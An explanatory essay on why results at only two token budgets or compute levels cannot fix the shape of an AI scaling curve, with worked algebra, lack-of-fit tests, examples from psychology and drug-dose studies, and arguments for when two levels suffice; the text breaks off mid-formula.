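# What two-point comparisons can and cannot show about how AI performance scales

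## What a comparison at two resource levels measures

Research on AI scaling studies how a system's performance depends on an input such as training compute, parameter count or inference budget. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The inference budget is the amount of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), time or money the model may use on a task after training. Developers use these relationships to decide how large a model to train, and evaluators use them to judge whether a test on a modest budget understates what a system can do. Testing many settings is expensive, so many claims about scaling rest on only two, such as a small and a large model or a low and a high token budget.

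In a hypothetical test, a model solves 40% of the tasks when it can use up to 1 million tokens per task, and 60% when it can use up to 10 million. These two results do not establish the shape of the curve relating score to token budget. Estimating the model's score at 3 million tokens, between the tested budgets, or at 100 million, well beyond them, therefore requires an assumption about that shape.

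### Levels, responses, slopes

A *resource level* is one setting of the input that the experimenter varies, such as 1 million or 10 million tokens. The *response* is the outcome measured at each level. Here it is the share of tasks solved, but elsewhere it may be a safety score or the loss, a measure of a model's prediction error on which lower is better. Much of this vocabulary comes from the design of experiments, the branch of statistics concerned with planning tests. Engineers often give each input only a "high" and a "low" setting, as *How do you select and scale the process variables?* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains. A *two-level comparison* of an AI system tests two settings of a single input.

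The *scaling curve* is the response as a function of the resource, with everything else set by a stated rule. The choice of rule can change the curve's shape. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) credits each attempt with its final score from the token count at which the attempt first reached that score, so its curves can flatten but never fall. A tester who instead cuts the model off at each budget and grades its current answer may well see a fall, because a model can abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Both methods produce legitimate curves for the same model. When the resource is training compute, the rule has to settle other matters, such as whether the training data grew along with the model.

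The *average slope* is the change in response between two levels divided by their distance on the chosen axis. With $R$ for the resource, $y$ for the response and a logarithmic axis for $R$, it is

$$\text{average slope} = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{\log_{10} R_2 - \log_{10} R_1} = \frac{60 - 40}{7 - 6} = 20 \text{ points per tenfold increase.}$$

Units vary between fields, so the same data can be reported as different numbers. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of AI agents, gives its slopes in Elo points (a rating scale from chess) per decade (tenfold increase) of tokens. Engineers often code the low level as −1 and the high level as +1, which puts the levels two units apart. The glossary in NIST's *Process Improvement* therefore halves the difference between the two results, and an engineer following it would report an effect of 10 for the invented pair.

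The average slope can also differ from the slope at a given budget. The model could gain all 20 points by 3 million tokens and then stop improving, or it could stay at 40% until 8 million and then climb steeply. In both cases, the average is 20 points per tenfold increase.

### More runs do not make more levels

Suppose the tester tries 100 tasks at each budget and treats each as an independent pass or fail. The 20-point difference then has a 95% margin of sampling error of about 14 percentage points either way. With 10,000 tasks at each budget, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. The tester then has a precise estimate of the average slope, but still has no result at 3 million tokens.

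NIST uses the word *replication* for repeated runs at the same settings. Replication gives an estimate of random error, the scatter that remains when nothing has changed. *Lack of fit* is a separate problem that arises when the analyst's formula omits a term that matters, such as one for curvature. A straight line passes exactly through any two averages, so a two-level comparison can't reveal lack of fit, however many runs go into each average.

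Some studies use many levels. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), for example, grades two models at 32 token budgets, from 500 to 16,000 in steps of 500. To judge how much a scaling result can support, a reader needs both the number of levels and the number of runs at each, and papers tend to emphasize whichever is larger.

### "Linear" means nothing until the axes are named

On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal numbers of tokens, a straight line through the invented pair rises 20 points over 9 million tokens, about 2.2 points per million, and passes through 44% at 3 million. On a logarithmic resource axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 3 million sits almost halfway between 1 million and 10 million, and a straight line through the same two results passes through nearly 50% there. Both lines are "linear", but their values at 3 million differ by about 5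 points because the axes differ.

*Curvature* also depends on the choice of axes, since it is the departure of the scaling curve from a straight line on those axes. *Standard Terminology Relating to Design of Experiments* gives a check for three equally spaced levels: if there is no curvature, the response at the middle level equals the average of the responses at the two ends. For the invented pair, that average is 50%. The middle level is 5.5 million tokens on an ordinary axis but about 3.2 million on a logarithmic one, so a rising curve that passes the check on one axis fails it on the other.

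Whether a test's budgets are evenly spaced depends on the axis. The 32 budgets in *When More Thinking Hurts* are evenly spaced on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis 17 of them fall within the last doubling, from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

AI scaling charts usually put the resource on a logarithmic axis because its range is too wide for a linear one. A straight line on such a chart means steeply diminishing returns. If the invented model kept gaining 20 points per tenfold increase, going from 40% to 60% would take 9 million extra tokens per task, going from 60% to 80% would take 90 million, and going from 80% to 100% would take 900 million. The rate of gain would fall from 8.7 points per extra million tokens at 1 million tokens to 0.87 at 10 million.

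Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) makes this its main criticism of how people read results on inference budgets. It argues that the straight line makes the system look better than it is, since steady progress along the line requires exponentially growing compute. The essay also proposes the name "log-x chart", partly because the established names are confusing. Chart makers call a plot with a logarithmic resource axis "linear-log" and one with a logarithmic response axis "log-linear". AI papers often use *log-linear* for a response that is straight when the resource is on a logarithmic axis, which is the sense used below.

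If the response is also on a logarithmic axis, a straight line represents a power law, meaning that the response changes by a constant factor, rather than a constant number of points, with each tenfold increase in the resource. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) examines the best-known historical case, a plot of loss against training compute in a 2020 OpenAI paper. The exponent was about 0.05, so halving the loss took twenty doublings of compute, a factor of roughly a million. The line runs from corner to corner of the printed chart because the chart stretches half an order of magnitude of loss over as much space as many orders of magnitude of compute.

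Technical scores alone don't show whether the extra resource is worth buying. Forethought grants that the financial value of a better system may rise much faster than its technical score, so the financial return could be good even when gains in the score are diminishing.

### Four shapes

Most scaling curves that researchers propose follow one of four formulas. In each, $R$ is the resource, counted in millions of tokens for the invented pair.

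**Log-linear:**

$$y = a + b \log_{10} R$$

Each tenfold increase adds the same $b$ points, and the invented pair gives $a = 40$ and $b = 20$.

**Power law with a floor:**

$$L = E + B R^{-c}$$

Here $L$ is a performance measure for which lower is better, such as loss or the share of tasks failed. Each tenfold increase in the resource shrinks the part of $L$ above the floor $E$ by a constant factor.

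**S-curve (logistic in log resource):**

$$y = \frac{k}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln R)}}$$

The response climbs slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again as it nears the ceiling $k$.

**Rise and fall:**

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2, \qquad x = \log_{10} R, \quad \beta_2 < 0$$

The response rises to a peak at $x = -\beta_1 / (2\beta_2)$ and declines beyond it, so the curve is *non-monotone*.

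The floor is the share of tasks the model would fail at any budget, so it also limits the score the model can reach. In the invented pair, the share of failed tasks drops from 60% to 40%. If the floor is zero, the model loses a third of its remaining failures with each tenfold increase. If the floor is 30%, the drop runs from 30 points above the floor to 10, and the model loses two thirds of its avoidable failures with each tenfold increase. The same two results fit both slow progress towards a perfect score and fast progress towards 70%. Scaling research has used formulas with and without a floor. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) surveys earlier forms, and in that survey the law from the 2020 OpenAI paper has no floor, while the form that later became the standard reference adds an explicit one. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) writes the floor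 as $a$ and calls it the "saturation level".

Near its ceiling, the S-curve is almost a power law, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows in a short derivation. If the ceiling is 1 and $z = \alpha + \beta \ln R$, then for large $z$ the curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $1 - e^{-z}$, and $e^{-z}$ equals $e^{-\alpha} R^{-\beta}$. The remaining gap to the ceiling therefore shrinks as a power of the resource. In its middle, the S-curve is hard to tell from a log-linear line. Its slope against $\ln R$ is proportional to $y(1-y)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and still 0.16 at 20% or 80%. Forethought describes benchmark curves that look straight over about that range and bend only when the chart covers a wider range of the resource. The invented pair, at 40% and 60%, falls where the two shapes nearly agree.

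The rise-and-fall formula is a quadratic, the standard first step beyond a straight line in NIST's *Response surface designs*. Real systems can behave this way; *When More Thinking Hurts* reports accuracy on competition mathematics that peaks at 12,000 tokens. One such curve for the invented pair is $y = 40 + 60x - 40x^2$, which passes through 40% at 1 million tokens and 60% at 10 million. It peaks at 62.5% near 5.6 million tokens. By 10 million it is falling at a rate of 20 points per tenfold increase, although the average slope between the two levels is a rise of 20 points per tenfold increase.

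Researchers can also join shapes end to end. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) connects several power-law segments, each nearly straight on two logarithmic axes, with bends of adjustable sharpness. Each bend adds three constants to estimate, by the count in *Practical Scaling Laws*: where it lies, how much the slope changes, and how smooth the turn is. Two results can fix two constants, which is enough for the log-linear line, and for the S-curve if its ceiling is assumed to be 100%, but not for the power law with an unknown floor or the rise-and-fall curve, which have three each.

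### Where the two positions part

One position is that results at two levels cannot show the shape of a curve, because infinitely many curves pass through any two points. An estimate of performance at 3 million or 100 million tokens therefore depends on the shape its author assumed, and more runs at the same two levels do not test that assumption.

The other view is that two levels are enough for some questions, such as whether more of the resource helps at all or how far apart two particular settings are. Adding a third level leaves fewer runs for that comparison, and McClelland (1997), in *Optimal Design in Psychological Research*, argues that spreading observations equally across many levels is often inefficient for what researchers want to know.

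Both sides agree that the average slope is 20 points. They disagree about how often the missing shape matters in practice, which is largely an empirical question about AI systems. Two levels plus a known curve may forecast capability tolerably well if measured capability stays close to that curve as training compute or inference budgets grow, but they will not if it bends away within the range that people care about. The worry is sharper for safety measures, because a response that reverses direction between two levels can make even the sign of the average slope misleading about what happens in between. Similarly, developers who compare two methods on small models need to know whether the better method at small scale is still better at large scale. There is also a practical dispute about when a third level is worth more than the extra runs the same money could buy.

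## The case that two levels cannot reveal a curve

The case against reading a curve from two levels starts with algebra that holds for any resource and any response. An analyst looking at the earlier invented pair, 40% at 1 million tokens per task and 60% at 10 million, might suspect that the scaling curve bends and want to estimate how much.

### Why the squared term drops out

The analyst codes the levels as engineers do, with $x = -1$ for 1 million tokens and $x = +1$ for 10 million. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold increase then covers two coded units, so 3.16 million tokens sits at $x = 0$ and 100 million at $x = 3$. The quadratic formula, with $\beta_2$ now free to take either sign, is

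$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2$$

Here $\beta_0$ (the intercept) is the response at the middle level, $\beta_1$ is the change per coded unit along a straight line, and $\beta_2$ is the curvature. Putting in the two results gives

$$40 = \beta_0 - \beta_1 + \beta_2$$
$$60 = \beta_0 + \beta_1 + \beta_2$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $\beta_1 = 10$. Adding them gives $\beta_0 + \beta_2 = 50$, but the two equations do not determine $\beta_0$ and $\beta_2$ separately. Because $x^2$ equals 1 at both levels, the squared term adds the same constant to every run, just as the intercept does. Statisticians call such terms *aliased*.

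Any value of $\beta_2$ therefore fits perfectly, as long as $\beta_0 = 50 - \beta_2$. The choice matters a great deal away from the two levels:

$$y(3.16 \text{ million}) = 50 - \beta_2, \qquad y(100 \text{ million}) = 80 + 8\beta_2$$

Three curves can pass exactly through 40% and 60% at the two measured levels and still give different forecasts for 100 million tokens. With $\beta_2 = 0$, the curve is a straight line that reaches 80%. With $\beta_2 = 2$, it passes through 48% midway between the two levels and reaches 96%. With $\beta_2 = -10$, it passes through 60% midway, peaks, and falls to zero. Under this formula, a bend that shifts the midway value by one percentage point shifts the forecast by eight.

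A different coding doesn't help. If $R$ is the number of tokens in millions, it is 1 or 10, and $R^2$ is 1 or 100. But $11R - 10$ is also 1 or 100 at those levels, so the squared term is again a combination of the constant and linear terms already in the formula. The same is true of a cube, a logarithm or any other function of $R$, because a straight line can always match its values at two levels.

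### A million runs, and no test of fit

Now let the tester repeat the whole benchmark $n$ times at each level. The usual fitting method, least squares, picks the coefficients that minimize the squared errors, and to get a unique answer it has to invert this matrix:

$$X^{\mathsf T}X = \begin{pmatrix} 2n & 0 & 2n \\ 0 & 2n & 0 \\ 2n & 0 & 2n \end{pmatrix}$$

The first and third rows are identical, so for any $n$ the determinant is zero and the matrix has no inverse. More runs give more precise estimates of $\beta_1$ and the sum $\beta_0 + \beta_2$, but they don't help separate $\beta_0$ from $\beta_2$.

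Statisticians have a standard test for whether a straight line is the wrong shape, and it fails here for the same reason. The test compares two kinds of scatter: how far the average at each level lies from the fitted line, and how far repeated runs at one level lie from their own average. For $m$ levels and $N$ runs, course notes from UC Irvine give the ratio as

$$F = \frac{SS_{\text{lack of fit}} / (m - 2)}{SS_{\text{pure error}} / (N - m)}$$

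where each $SS$ is a sum of squares. The divisors are *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information left for each kind of scatter.

Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* analyzes 11 observations of new checking accounts at six sizes of minimum deposit. The lack-of-fit sum of squares is 13,594 with 4 degrees of freedom, and the pure-error sum is 1,148 with 5. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives a ratio of about 14.8. If a straight line were correct, the ratio would usually be near 1, so the line describes these data poorly. If the data had covered only the smallest and largest deposits, $m$ would be 2 and the lack-of-fit part would have no degrees of freedom. The line would pass through both averages, so the lack-of-fit sum would also be zero, and the top of the ratio would be zero divided by zero. A tester with a million runs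 at each of two token budgets has 1,999,998 degrees of freedom for estimating random error but none for testing the line.

NIST's general requirement is two levels for a straight line, at least three for a quadratic and at least four for a cubic.

### Five forecasts from one pair

The quadratic is convenient for the proof, but few people would use it to forecast an AI system's score. Five other shapes also pass through both results, and four of them seem reasonable at first glance.

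| Assumed curve | Effect of more tokens | At 3.16 million | At 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | Each tenfold increase adds 20 points | 50% | 80% |
| Logistic with a 100% ceiling | Each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 | 50% | 77% |
| Power law in the failure rate, no floor | Each tenfold increase cuts failures by a third | 51% | 73% |
| Power law with a 62% ceiling | Each tenfold increase divides the gap to 62% by 11 | 55% | 62% |
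| Straight line in raw tokens | Each extra million adds 2.2 points | 45% | 260% |

The odds of success are 2 to 3 at the low budget and 3 to 2 at the high one, which is 2.25 times as high. The logistic multiplies the odds by 2.25 again for another tenfold increase, giving 3.375 to 1, or 77% success. The power law without a floor cuts failures by a third again, from 40% to about 27%. If success has a 62% ceiling, the gap below it has already shrunk from 22 points to 2, so the next tenfold increase can add less than 2 points.

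Scores can't follow a straight line in raw tokens all the way to 100 million, because the line would reach an impossible 260% there. They could still follow it up to 10 million and then bend, and the line's value of 45% at 3.16 million is plausible.

The first three curves are harder to separate. They lie within about one point of each other at the middle level, where a test would need roughly 10,000 independent tasks just to get its margin of error down to one point. At 100 million tokens they are almost 7 points apart. At 1 billion the log-linear curve reaches 100%, the logistic 88% and the power law 82%. With a moderately large benchmark, adding a run at 3.16 million could reveal the 62% ceiling or the raw-token line, but it would do little to show which of the other three to extrapolate.

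These differences can change a decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve 75% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a determined attacker could use 100 million tokens per task. The log-linear and logistic forecasts put the model over the threshold, while both power laws put it under. The same two measurements are consistent with either answer, so reporting the average slope more precisely would not settle the question.

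### Psychology and medicine

Other sciences faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. McClelland (1999), in *Representative and Efficient Designs*, discusses experiments on human judgment, in which a researcher varies a cue, such as an applicant's test score, and records how a judge's rating responds. Extreme cue values are the most informative if the only aim is to measure the slope of a straight line. The middle value may be worthless, because a flat line and a sloped one can cross there. McClelland then draws three rising curves between the same two ends: a quadratic, a line that climbs to a maximum and stays there, and one that stays at a baseline before it climbs. The end values can't distinguish these curves, and the middle value becomes the most useful because the curves lie farthest apart there.

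The levels that give the best estimate of the slope are therefore the worst for detecting the shape of the curve. McClelland's preference for the middle, however, depends on the three curves in the drawing, which all differ between the two ends. The log-linear, logistic and no-floor power-law curves for the invented pair differ mainly outside that range.

Moving two levels further apart gives a more precise slope if the true relationship is a straight line, but it also leaves more room for a bend in between. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* warns of this for people measured twice, and adds that the poor fit may go unnoticed. For a quadratic, the largest gap between the curve and the straight line joining two of its points grows with the square of the distance between them. On a log scale, two token budgets a hundredfold apart are twice as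 far apart as two budgets tenfold apart, so the undetected bend can be four times as large.

That paper is part of a long argument about *two-wave* studies, which measure the same people on two occasions. Rogosa and colleagues wrote in 1982 that "Two waves of data are better than one, but maybe not much better." Hawes, Littlefield and colleagues (2025) repeat the line in *Longitudinal analysis of the ABCD® study*, advising users of a US study that is following 11,880 children through adolescence. They explain that two waves can only estimate linear change, as the algebra shows, and so cannot determine the shape of development. Rogosa also compiled a list of nine myths about longitudinal research, hosted by Stanford, and the first is "Two Observations a longitudinal study make."

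*Statistical points and pitfalls* gives an example from medical education of what two measurements can miss. Students' average scores on three tests were 142, 159 and 176. The first and last tests alone show a gain of 34 points. The middle test shows that students gained 17 points in each interval, but the second interval was longer, so learning had slowed.

Singer and Willett, in a 2003 passage that *A Framework for Investigating Change over Time* quotes, make two complaints about two-wave studies. Two waves can't show whether change came at once, steadily or after a delay, and they can't separate true change from measurement error. The second problem is serious when a psychologist gets one measurement of each child at each age. An AI tester can estimate the error directly by rerunning the same model at the same budget as often as money allows, so only the first complaint, about the shape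 of change, carries over to AI.

Parsons and McCormick (2024), in *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, simulated 1,000 samples of 200 people, each growing along a straight line at their own rate. The estimated individual rates correlated with the true ones at only 0.41 with two time points and 0.57 with three. Using 2,000 people instead of 200 made no appreciable difference to the typical result. Because the true growth was linear, the low correlation with two time points came from noise in each person's measurements, not from missed curvature. The simulation therefore needs care when used to support the similar-looking claim that more runs can't replace more levels.

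The simulation also used the *first* two of five time points, and Parsons and McCormick left open whether a different two would do as badly. Two points further apart would probably do better. With equal noise at each time, the precision of one person's estimated slope is proportional to the sum of squared distances of the measurement times from their mean. That sum is 0.5 for the first two time points, 8 for the first and last, and 10 for all five, so much of the gain from extra time points in this design comes from covering a longer period. The estimated average rate across people was unbiased even with two time points. The study is therefore good evidence that two close, noisy measurements provide little information about individuals, but it is weak evidence about curves.

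Drug regulators apply the same argument about shape in their official advice. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), a non-binding guideline developed by an international expert group, states that comparing one dose with a placebo can show that a drug works but not how the response depends on the dose. Two active doses without a placebo yield a straight line, an approximation the guideline calls "usually not sufficiently informative." It recommends at least two doses plus a placebo, which makes three levels, and preferably more. It also advises that studies should usually aim to work out the dose-response function rather than compare individual pairs of doses.

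The advice came from experience with plateaus. Companies had often first sold drugs at doses well above the point where the benefit stopped increasing, and patients suffered the side effects. The guideline's examples include thiazide diuretics for high blood pressure, which at such doses disturbed patients' metabolism, for instance by lowering their potassium. The first approval of the AIDS drug zidovudine (AZT) was based on high-dose studies, and later studies found that lower doses worked as well and were far better tolerated. The FDA still considers that approval reasonable because patients urgently needed a treatment and more data were to follow. The guideline also mentions drugs that work less well at higher doses.

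Adding levels may not help if they all fall in the wrong range. According to the guideline, it is "all too common" to find at the end of a trial that every dose was on the plateau, or that none was high enough. Similarly, if two token budgets are both on a plateau, the average slope between them will be close to zero, and a tester might conclude that budget doesn't matter for the model when it matters a great deal at lower budgets.

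### Capability as a function of the resource

For AI evaluators, the drug regulators' advice means reporting capability as a function of the resource. The statement "the model solves 60% of the tasks" is then incomplete without the token budget and the grading rule. A fuller report would give the score at each budget tested, state the scale on which any fitted line is straight, and mark where the measurements end. With only two budgets, it would give both scores and the average slope, and present any value between or beyond them as an assumption. Whether real curves bend enough to justify this extra reporting is an empirical question, and groups such as the UK AI Security Institute have studied how scores respond to larger inference budgets.

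Testing a third level can show that an assumed curve has the wrong shape. A log-linear curve will fit any two results, whatever the true shape is, but a third result can miss the line by more than random error allows. Three levels still don't reveal the curve, and neither would thirty, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points.

A defender of two-level comparisons can accept all of this and reply that nobody forecasts from two results alone, since knowledge from elsewhere can supply the missing curvature. If many earlier models, each tested at many budgets, all had a $\beta_2$ between −1 and +1, the forecast for a new model at 100 million tokens is between 72% and 88%, which may be good enough. Engineers routinely rely on this kind of knowledge. NIST says that simple two-level designs assume a straight line, and reports that industrial processes hardly ever need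 anything beyond a quadratic, provided the engineer sets sensible limits and transforms the variables where necessary.

Even vague knowledge of the curve's shape narrows the range of possible scores. If the curve never falls, as some scoring rules guarantee, the score at 3.16 million tokens lies between 40% and 60%, and the score at 100 million lies between 60% and 100%. If each further tenfold increase also never adds more than the one before, the ranges tighten to 50–60% and 60–80%. Neither set of bounds requires choosing a specific formula, such as a logistic or a power law.

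The two results can't check the forecaster's prior knowledge. If the forecaster's beliefs about $\beta_2$ don't depend on the average of the two scores or on the slope, the experiment leaves those beliefs unchanged, and the forecaster can't tell a model that departs from the historical pattern from one that follows it. The FDA addressed the equivalent question for drugs by encouraging regulators to be open to modeling and to Bayesian methods, which combine prior beliefs with new data, but not as a substitute for trials at several doses. Whether AI evaluation needs to be as strict depends on how regular the scaling curves of AI systems have been, and on whether the question being asked requires a curve.

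## The case that two levels are enough for some questions

Suppose a developer sells access to a model with a cap of either 1 million or 10 million tokens per task. A customer choosing between the two doesn't need the score at 3 million. The invented scores of 40% and 60% are enough to show how much the higher cap improves performance, and moving some of the runs to a third budget would only make the estimate of that 20-point difference less precise.

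### Why the runs belong at the ends

If the response is a straight line and every run is equally noisy, the loss of precision depends only on where the runs sit. The least-squares estimate $b$ of the slope has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single run's random error, $x_i$ is the coded level of run $i$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average level. Runs far from the center add most to the denominator, and a larger denominator means a more precise slope.

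When $N$ runs are split equally between the ends of the coded scale, −1 and +1, each run's squared distance from the center is 1, so the squared distances sum to $N$. If the runs are spread evenly over three levels, those in the middle add nothing and the sum falls to $2N/3$. Over five levels, the average squared distance is one half, so the sum is $N/2$. The last column below applies this to the invented pair, with 200 attempts in total.

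| Where the runs go | Variance of the slope, relative to two ends | 95% margin on the 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | 1 | 14 points |
| Evenly over three levels | 1.5 | 17 points |
| Evenly over five levels | 2 | 19 points |
| Evenly over the whole range | 3 | 24 points |

A tester who spreads the attempts over the whole range can no longer distinguish the gain from zero. The tester would need 300 attempts over three levels, or 400 over five, to match the precision of 200 attempts split between the two ends.

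Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, advised experimenters fitting a linear function to put their observations in two equal groups, as far apart as feasible. McClelland gave psychologists the same advice in 1997 because inefficient designs were becoming more expensive. He added that levels left to random sampling are usually even less efficient than spreading observations equally across levels. An analyst who compares whatever model sizes developers have released has the same problem.

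Smith also worked out where to place observations when fitting polynomials up to the sixth degree. The design with the smallest worst-case error inside the range uses just enough levels to determine the formula's constants, which means two for a line and three for a quadratic. This leaves no spare level for checking the formula, so Smith also studied a compromise that spreads observations evenly and adds extra ones at the ends.

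The advice to test at extreme levels has practical limits. In the 1999 essay on judgment studies, McClelland considers how an admissions committee weighs test scores against grades. The most informative imaginary applicants would combine a perfect test score with a grade average of zero, or the reverse, but expert judges would dismiss such cases as absurd. An AI tester can make the same mistake by choosing a token budget too small for the model to finish reading the task. Extreme levels can also differ in cost. If a run at 10 million tokens costs ten times as much as one at 1 million, a tester with a fixed sum to spend gets the most precise slope by doing about three times as many runs at 1 million as at 10 million.

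### If the line is only roughly straight

Two levels can still be the better choice when the tester suspects a bend. Gelman (2000), in *Should We Take Measurements at an Intermediate Design Point?*, considers a study of pest-control treatments meant to reduce asthma symptoms in children, where the researchers could also have tested a partial treatment. Under assumptions about nonlinearity that Gelman calls reasonable, the best design has no intermediate measurements unless the sample is very large, because a moderate sample would rarely detect the bend. With 200 attempts spread over three token budgets, for example, the middle score would have to lie about 15 points off the straight line between the other two to be distinguishable from noise.

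This argument is weaker for automated benchmarks, where a tester can sometimes run tens of thousands of attempts. It is also only about which design to choose. A tester who skips the middle budget because a bend would be hard to detect still has no evidence that the curve is straight.

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, reached a different recommendation because they had a different goal. They wanted to place the runs so that a fitted line stays close to the true curve across the whole range from −1 to +1, when that curve is a quadratic. Their measure of error adds sampling error to the error from missing the bend. If only sampling error matters, the runs should go as far out as possible. If only the bend matters, the typical (root mean square) distance of the runs from the center should be 0.58. The best distance is 0.62 when the two errors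 are equally large, and only 0.72 even when sampling error is four times as large.

When a line is slightly wrong, the best design can thus still have two levels, but they are closer to the center of the range. For a range of 1 million to 10 million tokens, a distance of 0.62 from the center puts the two budgets near 1.5 million and 6.5 million. The earlier example with a curvature of −10 passes through 40%, 60% and 60% at the low, middle and high budgets. A line through its two ends misses it by 7.3 points on average (root mean square), while a line through two budgets at a distance of 0.58 misses by 3.0 points. Moving the budgets inward makes the variance of the slope up to three times as large. Box and Draper also wanted the design to reveal a bad fit, so they added runs at the center.

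### What two results can settle

Two levels can establish that the response changed. With 100 tasks at each budget, the gain is 20 points, give or take 14, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If the tester held everything else fixed, the budget must have mattered somewhere between 1 million and 10 million tokens, whatever the curve looks like. If the curve is smooth, its slope is exactly 20 points per tenfold increase at some budget in between, though the two results don't show where. Equal scores at both budgets would show much less, since the curve could be flat or could rise and fall back.

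The average slope describes only the two levels tested, so it also needs no assumption about the shape of the response. It can mislead when used to predict the response at a third level, but even that works well if the response is linear. *Design for Optimal Prediction in Simple Linear Regression* (1965) reports that, for predictions near the ends of the tested range, splitting the observations evenly between two levels is about 90% as efficient as the best possible allocation.

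Two levels can also show that a forecast was wrong. Suppose an analyst predicts beforehand that each tenfold increase in tokens will halve a model's failures. The model fails 60% of the tasks at 1 million tokens, so the forecast for 10 million is 30% failures, or a score of 70%. The actual score is 60%. With 100 tasks at each budget, the margin of error on the gap between forecast and result is almost 11 points, so a 10-point miss doesn't rule the forecast out. With 10,000 tasks, the margin is about 1 point, and the same miss clearly does. More runs at the same two budgets can therefore expose a wrong prediction about either one, even though they can't reveal the curve's shape.

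The analyst has to make the forecast before seeing the second score, because anyone who has seen both can always find a formula that fits, including a power law that cuts failures by a third. A successful forecast is also weaker evidence than a failed one, because many other curves could have produced the same prediction.

Two measurements can also show that output is not proportional to input. Suppose one AI agent fixes 12 software bugs in a day and ten agents working in parallel fix 84. If output were proportional, ten agents would fix 120, so the results rule that out. The tester may also know a third point without measuring it, which in this case is that zero agents fix zero bugs. With that point, the results show that the relationship is curved, because the first agent added 12 fixes and the next nine added an average of only 8 each. If the ten agents had fixed 120 bugs, the results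 would have been consistent with proportionality but would not have proved it, since five agents might still fix fewer than 60.

Using zero as a known point works only if a model that does no work is certain to score zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, such a model still scores about 25% by guessing, just as some patients recover on a placebo. The comparison also has to use a linear axis, because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

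### Bounds without a formula

Assumptions such as "more tokens never hurt" and "returns diminish" narrow down the shape of a curve without fully determining it. The economist Charles Manski built a method on assumptions of this kind in *Monotone Treatment Response* (1997). He considers every response curve that passes through a person's observed treatment and outcome and also satisfies the assumption, then combines the results across the population. Economists usually see only one point on each person's curve, but an AI tester can get two points on the same curve by rerunning a model at a second token budget.

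The bounds given earlier for the invented pair follow from two assumptions. If the score never falls, it must stay between the two results inside the tested range and at or above 60% beyond it. If each further tenfold increase in tokens also adds no more than the one before, the curve can't lie below the straight line joining the two results, which raises the minimum at 3.16 million tokens to 50%. The curve also can't rise faster than 20 points per tenfold increase beyond 10 million, which caps the score at 100 million at 80%.

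| Assumption about the curve | Score at 3.16 million | Score at 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | 40–60% | 60–100% |
| Never falls, and each extra *token* adds no more than the one before | 45–60% | 60–100% |
| Never falls, and each *tenfold increase* adds no more than the one before | 50–60% | 60–80% |

Anyone who claims "diminishing returns" therefore has to name the axis, as with "linear." Returns so often diminish per extra token that the assumption is easy to accept, but it doesn't narrow the forecast for 100 million.

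The same assumptions can't give tighter bounds, because a log-linear curve gives 50% and 80% at the two budgets, while a curve that jumps to 60% just after 1 million tokens and then stays flat gives 60% at both. The bounds are still narrow enough for some decisions. If a developer's extra safeguards start at a score of 85%, the developer would know that the model stays below that threshold at 100 million tokens. If they start at 75%, the developer couldn't tell whether the model would reach it.

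Sampling error affects the bounds. The 80% cap is twice the higher score minus the lower one, so its margin of error is larger than that of either score. That margin is 21 points either way with 100 tasks at each budget, and about 2 points with 10,000.

Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, show how combining assumptions can tighten such bounds. They estimated how much schooling raises earnings, using a US survey that began in 1979. They assumed that returns to schooling diminish and that, at any given level of schooling, people who chose more would on average have earned at least as much as people who chose less. Their upper bounds were substantially lower than those from diminishing returns alone, and fell within the range of point estimates from earlier studies.

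The bounds hold only if their assumptions do, and the assumption of diminishing returns fails on the lower half of an S-curve. Suppose a model scores 2% at 1 million tokens and 10% at 10 million. If returns diminish with each tenfold increase, its score at 100 million can be at most 18%. But if the scores follow a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of success by more than five, and the score at 100 million is 38%. The cap is then too low, which is the more serious error for a dangerous capability because a low score looks reassuring just before the steep part of the curve.

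Returns per tenfold increase in tokens can't diminish at every budget. If they did, the invented model would score 20% or less with 100,000 tokens and zero or less with 10,000. A score can't be negative, so the curve must flatten at the low end, and above that flat stretch the gains must grow before they shrink.

The other assumption fails if performance falls as compute grows. The earlier rise-and-fall example for the invented pair drops to zero at 100 million tokens. Its returns diminish throughout, so it stays under the 80% cap, but it falls below the 60% minimum. Grading by the best result so far prevents such a drop for inference budgets. Training compute has no such guarantee, because a larger model is a different model and may do worse.

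### Earlier models as hidden data

Forecasters can narrow their estimate by borrowing a formula from earlier models. Suppose those models make a forecaster 95% sure that the score at 3.16 million tokens lies within one point of the average of the scores at the two ends. A tester would need about 10,000 attempts at that budget to measure the score that precisely, so using the formula is in effect adding 10,000 attempts that nobody made on the new model.

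In 2024 several groups tried versions of this with training runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) uses a formula with five constants, of the familiar form

$$L = E + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

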